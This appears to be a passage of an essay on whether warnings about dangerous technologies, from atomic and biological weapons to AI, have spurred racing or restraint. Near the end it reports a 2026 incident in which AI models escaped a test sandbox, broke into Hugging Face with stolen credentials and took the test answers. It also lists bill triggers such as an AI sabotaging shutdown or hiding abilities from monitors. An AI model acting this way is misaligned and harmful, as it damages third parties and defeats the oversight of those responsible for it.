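The story illustrates Bostrom's point that hiding an idea can reveal its value, but Flyorov's letter may have had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography that spells his name differently, leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. A 1995 article in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that the letter would have been enough by itself. Flyorov also didn't have to introduce anyone to the idea. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) recounts that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium commission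 in July 1940. The German invasion of 1941 had interrupted its work.

Even much better information had no immediate effect. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a spy in London sent Moscow the MAUD report in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick. Almost a year later, after Stalin had also received intelligence about German work, he signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

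The resulting project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945. That May its leaders asked for another 400 people for their main laboratory. After the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

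The American bomb thus increased Soviet effort far more than Flyorov's warning and the stolen report combined. The end of the war also freed people and money, so the contrast somewhat overstates Hiroshima's influence. Still, Stalin gave the bomb project priority even though the ruined country badly needed workers elsewhere.

The development of the hydrogen bomb followed the same pattern of rivalry. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Soviet interest began with intelligence about American research, and that President Truman's decision to pursue the weapon in January 1950 made the work more urgent. Truman's advisers had disagreed, and those in favour won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, although the United States had no information about any Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the test of August 1953.

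### Ishii and the Geneva ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to a story often repeated in histories of Japan's biological weapons, an army doctor called Shiro Ishii read about the ban and concluded that weapons bad enough to outlaw must be worth having. Ishii toured laboratories in Europe and North America from 1928 to 1930 and then pressed the army to start a biological weapons programme, which it did in 1932. The programme's best-known part, Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and the army spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns.

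Unlike al-Qaeda, Ishii largely succeeded. His weapons killed a great many civilians, though they never decided a campaign and sometimes infected Japanese troops. If the ban gave him the idea, this is the worst known case of a warning backfiring.

Historians have good reason to doubt that it was decisive. The story depends largely on later accounts of what Ishii thought, and he promoted the programme tirelessly, giving different people different reasons for it. At a Soviet trial in 1949, former subordinates remembered him saying that other great powers were preparing for biological war, and that Japan needed new weapons because it was short of metals. The trial served Soviet propaganda, but historians have confirmed much of what the defendants said about the programme.

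The timing also points to other causes. German agents had infected enemy horses and mules during the First World War, and France had begun its own research before the Geneva conference, so Ishii, a bacteriologist in the Japanese army, could have learned of the idea elsewhere. Seven years passed between the protocol and his first laboratory, and in that time Japan seized Manchuria, where the army could supply him with prisoners and keep outsiders away. The ban may have caught his interest, but he could have done little without powerful patrons and occupied territory.

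The protocol also reached dozens of other governments. Many never developed biological weapons, and those that did usually acted out of fear that an enemy was developing them. One man's reaction is not evidence of how common that reaction was.

### When alarm led to restraint

In the most successful case of restraint, the researchers themselves called for it. By 1973 American biologists could insert DNA from one organism into bacteria, which then copied it. This technique is called recombinant DNA. Some researchers feared that they might accidentally make a common gut bacterium cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the danger.

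As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued detailed rules based on these principles in June 1976.

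There is unusually good evidence that the letter caused the halt, because it called for a specific halt and researchers complied at once. Few people had to agree, and most of them knew one another, depended on the same public funders and expected to resume soon. The experiments of greatest concern stopped for about seven months, although later rules delayed some of them for longer.

After that the field grew quickly. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech 21 months later, in April 1976. In 1978 its scientists and their partners used bacteria to make human insulin, and regulators approved the drug in 1982. The government also began relaxing its rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

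It is hard to tell whether the warning contributed to this growth. The controversy put recombinant DNA in the newspapers, which may have helped investors notice it, but the ability to make valuable drugs in bacteria was enough to attract them. The technique was also only about a year old when the pause began, and new techniques often spread quickly. There is little sign that the pause led to a burst of extra progress afterward, or that it set the field back much.

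In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gained little from showing poorer countries that a cheaper way to kill large numbers of people would work. To discourage imitators, he recommended giving up biological weapons and outlawing them. In 1972 governments agreed on a treaty banning them.

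The United States did show restraint, but it gave up little, since many officers doubted that the weapons had much military use. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but violated it from ratification in 1975 onward, building what the foreword to Leitenberg's study calls the largest covert biological weapons programme the world had seen. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

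The Soviet programme also drew on the new genetics. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped convince Soviet leaders that genetics could produce better weapons. They had made the main decisions before Berg's letter appeared in July 1974, so the letter cannot have given them the idea. Someone who knew only the dates of Asilomar and the Soviet expansion could easily have blamed the warning for the expansion.

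### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases are not a random sample of warnings. People remember Zawahiri's message and Ishii's supposed reasoning for their irony, and a warning that nobody acted on makes a poor story. This can make backfires seem much more common than they are. Suppose people have warned about 200 technologies, and in four cases (2%) a warning led somebody to build the dangerous thing. If writers describe three of those four cases but only ten of the other 196, readers will see backfires in three of 13 cases, or 23%.

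Famous successes have the same problem. Szilard became a popular example of someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and reduced its dangers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study in which Grace checked whether the story was true. AI Impacts has since looked for other early efforts to prevent a distant risk, choosing cases by how closely they resemble the problem of AI. This is more careful than collecting anecdotes, but the list still cannot show how often warnings work.

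On the other hand, the known cases may understate how often warnings backfire. Historians know what Zawahiri thought only because a journalist happened to buy computers that held the evidence. Others may have started a weapons programme after hearing a warning and never written down why. Government archives stay closed for decades, and a programme that remained secret would not be among the known cases. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the true rate.

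People in these cases also reacted in two different ways. Zawahiri said he had learned of a type of weapon he had overlooked, while Truman already knew about the hydrogen bomb and feared that Stalin would get it first. A warning is much more likely to affect someone in Zawahiri's position. Someone worried about a rival pays more attention to the rival's spending, tests and products, and would keep worrying even if the warnings stopped.

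A single message can provoke both reactions, as Einstein's did when he told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. Warnings about AI often combine the same two claims. But by 2026 any government can see what its rivals' AI systems do, and needs no warning to feel threatened. The comparison with Zawahiri fits better in the years when few wealthy or powerful people had thought much about AI.

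Another large difference is that companies can sell AI to the public. The atomic bomb had no such market, and its builders depended on frightened governments for money, so warnings can plausibly explain more of the bomb's progress than of AI's. The prospect of profit also makes restraint harder. Joliot refused to keep quiet partly because he wanted funding for nuclear power, and by 1940 Szilard was proposing extra pay for young physicists in return for not publishing. Recombinant DNA is a closer match for AI in this respect, but hardly anyone was making money from it yet when biologists agreed to pause.

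Finally, technical difficulty stopped several of the people whose attention the warnings had drawn, but it may not hold others back for as long in future. Bergen cites a test in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available. He now takes the danger of terrorists making pathogens more seriously than their past attempts alone would justify.

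Someone trying to build powerful AI also faces different obstacles. Zawahiri had a few thousand dollars and could not find a competent specialist willing to work for him. A billionaire or a large company that took a warning about AI seriously could hire good researchers openly and legally. They might still fail to match the leading companies, as Meta and xAI did after spending billions, but they would get much further than al-Qaeda did.

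## Whether warnings about AI helped create the leading AI companies

In 2015 Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, a laboratory to build AI, after coming to see AI as possibly the biggest near-term threat to human existence. People who think warnings speed up AI development cite OpenAI more than any other example. Some also cite DeepMind, founded in 2010, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021.

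On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others and now runs it, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

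Altman had motives for saying this whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky had accused OpenAI of ruining humanity's chances of survival, and the post implied that he was partly responsible. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, which *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, treats as trolling. Altman also thought acceleration was good. Later that month, he wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang.

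Even so, Altman helped decide to start OpenAI and knew what had influenced that decision, but he had no direct knowledge of how DeepMind got its funding.

### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Few investors would consider a company that had no product and wanted to build AGI, so the founders hoped to get money from Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed MIRI, and had helped start its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit and met Thiel at a party at his house. According to several accounts, Yudkowsky introduced them.

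Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about why the bishop and the knight have different strengths even though players value them equally. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, which Business Insider describes as DeepMind's first significant investment.

Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind get funding, but it is less clear that a warning about AI did. The summit brought together people who feared superhuman AI and people who were eager for it, and Yudkowsky himself had set out to build it before he began warning about it. Nothing in Hassabis's account suggests that Thiel invested out of fear.

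Legg is a better example of someone who accepted the warnings and built AI anyway. He has said that a book by Ray Kurzweil, an optimistic futurist, convinced him that AGI was coming. But in a 2011 interview, a year after co-founding a company to create AI, he called it the greatest risk to humanity this century.

Some of DeepMind's later investors were openly worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had taken up AI safety as a cause after reading Yudkowsky. Retellings sometimes exaggerate his role. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave the impression that both had backed the company from the start, but Tallinn replied that he had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1%. Musk also invested, and said he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money.

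Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for several hundred million dollars. The DeepMind investors who were worried about AI now had no say in the company, and Musk soon came to see DeepMind as the main danger.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that a superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. According to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, an online collection of the founders' correspondence, Musk and Altman both read it and met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Yudkowsky had also helped persuade Musk to take the risk seriously, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*.

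In early 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls. He thanked several people, including the head of MIRI, for reading drafts of his posts on the subject.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, which would pay researchers well while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. His reasoning matches the fourth premise of the argument against warnings almost exactly.

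A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI, treat safety as "a first-class requirement" and start with seven to ten people. He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation. Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed.

Musk at first meant to stay in the background, but by November he was promising whatever amount of his time would be useful, even if his companies SpaceX and Tesla suffered for it. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote in an email, "then action should follow belief". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the email among the exhibits from a later lawsuit. Musk also thought that the $100 million the founders planned to announce would sound hopeless next to the budgets of Google and Facebook.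 He told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

Musk was as afraid of Google as he was of AI. He testified in 2026 that he had asked Larry Page, one of Google's founders, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). The story comes mainly from Musk, and published accounts disagree about whether the two men fell out in 2013 or later. But Musk's private emails from the time clearly show this fear. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would mean one mind ruling the world.

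Musk, like Einstein in his letter to Roosevelt, feared both the technology and a rival, and he needed both fears to act as he did. Without the warnings about AI, he would have had little reason to care which company led a field in which he had no business. If he had feared AI but not Google, he might have kept funding safety research, to which he gave $10 million in January 2015.

OpenAI's founders also heard the overhang argument and set it aside. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought that OpenAI's plan to publish its work could make the world less safe, and linked to an essay by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the worry to the others. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and a finished system can improve itself very quickly, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware".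 Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He also thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

Three months later Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk described OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

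### How far to trust the founders

Much of this correspondence is public because the founders fell out. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after the others refused to give him control. He later sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission when it took billions from Microsoft and created a for-profit arm.

*Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026) notes that Musk and Altman, who agreed on little else, both testified during the three-week trial that they had founded OpenAI to keep powerful AI away from the wrong people. Both benefited from saying so, because Musk's case depended on showing that the others had betrayed a charitable purpose, while Altman could present the for-profit arm as the only way to keep serving that purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the trial depended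 on whom the jurors would believe.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) stresses that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not show why the founders started OpenAI.

The 2015 emails between Altman and Musk are better evidence than the testimony, because the two were not yet enemies and didn't expect a court to read what they wrote. Altman was asking Musk for money and may have stressed what he knew Musk cared about, but he had published the same fears on his blog about three months earlier.

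Other people think the fear was partly an excuse. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, doubted that love of humanity was driving anyone in the trial. "It's power," he told Axios (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). A reader of the emails guessed that if Page had been more careful, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else.

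If Musk would have started an AI laboratory anyway, the warnings deserve little of the credit or blame. But even an ambitious person has to get the idea that AI is the most important thing in the world, and the documents suggest that Musk and Altman got it largely from people who were warning about AI.

### Yudkowsky's verdict

In a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, published as *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky recalled a conference on the dangers of AI that Musk attended. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally notice the dangers. Instead, he said, the conference led to OpenAI, "which was fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

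Yudkowsky objected mainly to how the founders understood the problem. They worried about who would control AGI and hoped to keep it safe by spreading it widely. He thought nobody knew how to control it at all. Even a team that managed to build a limited, safe system would have to guard it, because anyone who got a copy could remove the limits. In his view, sharing the technology would therefore give more people the means to destroy the world.

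Two years earlier he had written on Twitter that nothing else the people involved in OpenAI's launch had done was comparably important, and that the launch had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among AI researchers. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a 2021 forum discussion of these remarks, readers argued about whether that spirit had existed. One doubted that cooperation would have gone well in the following years even without OpenAI.

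Yudkowsky also has a stake in this history, because he opposes all the leading AI companies, of which OpenAI is the most famous. He also blames what Musk did with the warning rather than the decision to warn him. He told Bankless that Musk chose openness because friends had been calling him a Luddite, which is a guess about Musk's motives. Still, he and Altman agree on the main point, that OpenAI grew out of the warnings, even though they have opposite interests and draw opposite lessons.

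### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Many of OpenAI's staff took the warnings seriously, and some came to distrust its leaders. In late 2020 and early 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led its research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. They have said they wanted a company more firmly committed to safety. According to a *New York Times* article quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, they first asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the attempt.

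Anthropic's first backers had also heard the warnings. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent supporter of work on existential risks, led a $580 million round the next year. Few ordinary investors would have invested that much in a company without a product before ChatGPT, so the warnings probably helped Anthropic raise early funding more than they had helped DeepMind.

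Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts that Thiel warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger. The board dismissed Altman that November, with Sutskever's vote, and discussed a merger with Anthropic before Altman returned a few days later. Sutskever left in May 2024. The next month he and two others founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product was a safe superhuman AI. The company planned to advance the AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and by September it had raised $1 billion.

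Concern about one AI company repeatedly led people to found another. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they feared DeepMind's owner, Google. Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start another company. Musk, who was still complaining about OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. The founders wanted AI in safer hands each time, but each new company increased the number of competitors.

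The later companies probably did less to speed up AI than the earlier ones. By June 2024 the largest technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and a famous scientist could have raised money to build superintelligence whatever reason he gave.

### How many years the warnings gained

Much of modern AI was developed by people who were not motivated by warnings about it. The Toronto team that won the 2012 image-recognition contest wanted to show that neural networks worked. Google started Google Brain in 2011 for scientific and commercial reasons, and Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation.

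OpenAI's main contribution was to bet early on making language models much larger. In 2020, its rivals had the hardware and the published methods to do the same but lacked the conviction. One participant in the 2021 discussion thought OpenAI had sped up the race by making it public knowledge that larger models reliably work better, which attracted new competitors and investment. The participant conceded that this would presumably have happened eventually.

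OpenAI's founders mostly recruited people who would have worked on AI anyway. Sutskever, for example, came from Google Brain. In early 2016 one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, while OpenAI's standard offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. The mission persuaded some researchers to accept less money, but most would otherwise have stayed at a large company and done similar work. OpenAI did bring them together in a lab where people were willing to try scaling.

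Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the time gained, but a rough one is possible. In October 2019 Google released T5, a language model trained with about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3, which appeared seven months later. Without OpenAI, the delay in reaching GPT-3's scale would have depended on how fast Google or somebody else increased the compute for its largest language models after T5. The table shows how long a tenfold increase would take at three rates of growth, and the resulting delay, which is that time minus the seven months.

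| Yearly growth in compute without OpenAI | Time from T5 to a model like GPT-3 | Delay compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 17 months | 10 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 18 months |
| Twofold | 40 months | 33 months |

Fivefold growth is the actual trend for the largest AI models, but OpenAI helped set that trend, so fivefold is probably too fast for a world without OpenAI. Even with GPT-3 to copy, the big American technology companies took well over a year to announce a larger model of the same kind, which Microsoft and Nvidia did in October 2021. Twofold growth may be too slow, since Google had plenty of money and its own chips, and its researchers kept finding that bigger models did better.

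A fair guess is that there is a 50% to nearly 100% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings. The founding emails begin with the danger of AI, and it seems unlikely that Musk would have promised to bring a nonprofit's funding up to $1 billion if he had not been worried about that danger. But OpenAI might still have existed, because Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted to build AGI, and Altman was looking for ambitious projects.

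The warnings probably brought models like GPT-3 forward by between five and 33 months. The low figure is the shortest delay multiplied by the lowest chance, and the high figure is the longest delay multiplied by the highest chance. The middle delay and a chance of 75% give between 13 and 14 months, which is a reasonable single estimate.

The range rests on one comparison between two models and on a guess about the founders. It would be too high if some other small company had made the same bet, and too low if Google's researchers had depended on OpenAI's example more than is assumed here. Google's BERT, for instance, came out four months after OpenAI's first GPT model and built on the same idea of training a transformer on large amounts of text before giving it a specific task.

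ChatGPT raises the same issue, because it did more than GPT-3 to start the investment boom. Several companies were close to releasing something similar. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers who were impatient with Google's caution, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. On 1 October Altman told OpenAI's board, in an email that Willison reproduces, that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability or someone else did. OpenAI had shelved its own chatbot that autumn, and changed its mind partly because of the excitement over image generators such as Stable Diffusion. If OpenAI had existed but held ChatGPT back, the public would probably have had a comparable chatbot within a year or so. But these rivals had learned from GPT-3, so without OpenAI their chatbots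 would have come later too.

Commercial motives also quickly replaced fear of AI. In September 2016, nine months after the launch, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of compute for $10 million if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that, without dramatic change, its chance of being relevant was 0%. Microsoft, whose executives were worried about Google's products, provided the billions. The warnings helped create an organisation that Microsoft could invest in, and ordinary business rivalry motivated most of the funding that followed.

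If half of any early gain is later lost, as in the guess mentioned above, a gain of 13 or 14 months would by now have shrunk to about seven.

The estimate leaves out DeepMind's own research, which focused on games and the brain in those years and so had little direct effect on the arrival of large language models. The estimate already includes DeepMind's larger effect, which was to frighten Musk.

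### Whether worried founders made the companies more careful

The founders' defenders say that someone was going to build these systems, and that it is better if the builders are worried about them. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have warned about extinction, while those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismiss the idea. If the warnings had not inspired anyone to found a company, people who dismiss the danger might be running all the leading projects.

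Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for Altman during the board crisis. He called Altman's record on safety far from perfect but "way better than most alternatives". Achiam pointed out that he would profit if OpenAI did well. He had not always taken the company's side, though. In 2019 he opposed commercialising AI because he feared what the incentives would do to OpenAI.

Yudkowsky thinks the differences between the companies are too small to matter. He considers OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. "None of this makes a difference," he wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*. He wants the law to treat all the companies the same. His conclusion follows if nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, since a careful builder would then fail as surely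 as a careless one. Someone who thinks the problem is difficult but solvable has more reason to care who builds the AI.

A participant in the 2021 discussion raised a different objection. Most of OpenAI's best safety researchers had left by then and could probably have found jobs at DeepMind if OpenAI had never existed, so the participant didn't count their work as a benefit of founding OpenAI. The participant also saw the extra competitor as a harm, because slowing down is harder when two leading laboratories have to agree to it than when there is only one.

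The alternatives may also have been less reckless than the defence assumes. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. By its own account, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI, which had itself begun as an attempt to make AI safe, released ChatGPT that November. Within months, the competition had led both Google and Anthropic to release chatbots of their own.

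The founders' worries have probably made the companies spend more on safety research and speak more openly about the danger than Microsoft or Meta would have in their place, but they have not slowed the companies down. In June 2026, Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford GSB, 2026). He feared a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep up with them.

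## How governments, companies and the public have responded to warnings since 2023

Before 2023, most warnings about AI reached a small number of wealthy or technically trained people. Since then they have reached almost everyone who follows the news, including the national security officials whom Karnofsky worried about most. We can therefore look for evidence of whether warnings mainly lead to racing or restraint by checking whether companies and governments sped up after hearing them, or whether somebody powerful slowed down.

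### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a halt if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Calo criticised followed two months later.

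No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. He had incorporated it 13 days before the letter appeared, which suggests that the alarm of that spring did not drive him to start it.

Governments reacted more than companies did. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain also founded a government institute to test AI models. President Biden had just ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold no run had yet reached. None of this slowed AI development, and Britain announced at the summit that it would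 triple its planned spending on AI supercomputers to £300 million.

Politicians may instead have been responding to the products, which any minister could try. When the letter came out, ChatGPT was less than four months old and GPT-4 had been available for eight days. The products probably explain why governments took up AI in 2023 at all, but the warnings help explain why a summit of heads of government discussed catastrophe as well as jobs and privacy.

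The concern did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the next day he and Altman announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. At the next major summit, in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had feared in 2023 that campaigners had won attention too soon, and had expected political interest to fade in roughly this way, though by 2028.

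### An essay that warned and urged a race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would soon follow and decide military competition between countries. Like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the essays warned about both a technology and a rival country.

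Aschenbrenner argued that safety depended on speed. If the United States reached the critical stage one or two years ahead of China, it could use some of that time to make its systems safe. If the lead was only a month or two, both countries would rush through the most dangerous period with no time for precautions. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their work as closely as military secrets. He estimated that stealing their unpublished methods could help China as much as a tenfold or greater increase in compute. He accepted that strict security would slow American research, but thought it better to keep the whole lead at 90% of the speed than to lose it to theft.

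Aschenbrenner's essays may also be an attention hazard. He published the case for believing in AGI on a public website, even though he considered it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably did not yet believe in it. He also wrote approvingly of Szilard's campaign for secrecy.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The proposal resembled Aschenbrenner's, and he may have influenced it. But the commission had been urging Congress to compete harder with China for two decades, and Congress did not create the programme. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. American talk of a new Sputnik moment in January 2025 followed a demonstration rather than a warning, when the Chinese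 company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

There is no public sign that the essays started a crash programme in China either. AI Plus, the large AI policy that Beijing announced in August 2025, aimed to get factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. Some investors did back Aschenbrenner's ideas directly. By 2025 he was running a fund of more than $1.5 billion that bought shares in companies likely to profit from the growth of AI, but buying existing shares does little to build data centres.

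Aschenbrenner had asked his readers to race, so even if they had done so, the case would be weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. The argument against warnings is about people who hear a call for caution and race anyway.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went much further than its 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including AlexNet co-inventor Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

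The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Campaigners commissioned the poll, but large majorities also favour regulation in other surveys.

No government adopted the ban and no leading company changed its plans. In December Trump signed an order against state laws on AI, which were then the main American attempt to regulate it. This fits the view that warnings change little. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Much else had happened since the statement, so it may not have been what prompted him.

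### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models away from the open internet.

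According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models escaped by finding an unknown flaw in a server that stores copies of downloaded files, then gaining further permissions until they reached a machine with internet access. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that they used stolen credentials and more security flaws to break into the company's live systems and take the answers.

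Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

People disagreed about how much the incident meant. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that somebody had directed a system to find security flaws and it had found them. The analyst Brian Jackson similarly said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Some people called it a marketing stunt, which is hard to believe because the victim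 had already reported the crime to the police.

Jackson and Thierer are right that the models did not choose their own goal. But OpenAI tried and failed to confine them, and it learned what they had done only after another company caught them. The incident showed people who wanted a powerful hacking tool that one existed, and it gave the public less reason to trust developers to control such tools.

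### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability in an emergency.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow such an order. They include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from monitoring systems or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Officials would have to choose a response in proportion to the danger, such as cutting the system's computing power before shutting it down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.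 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

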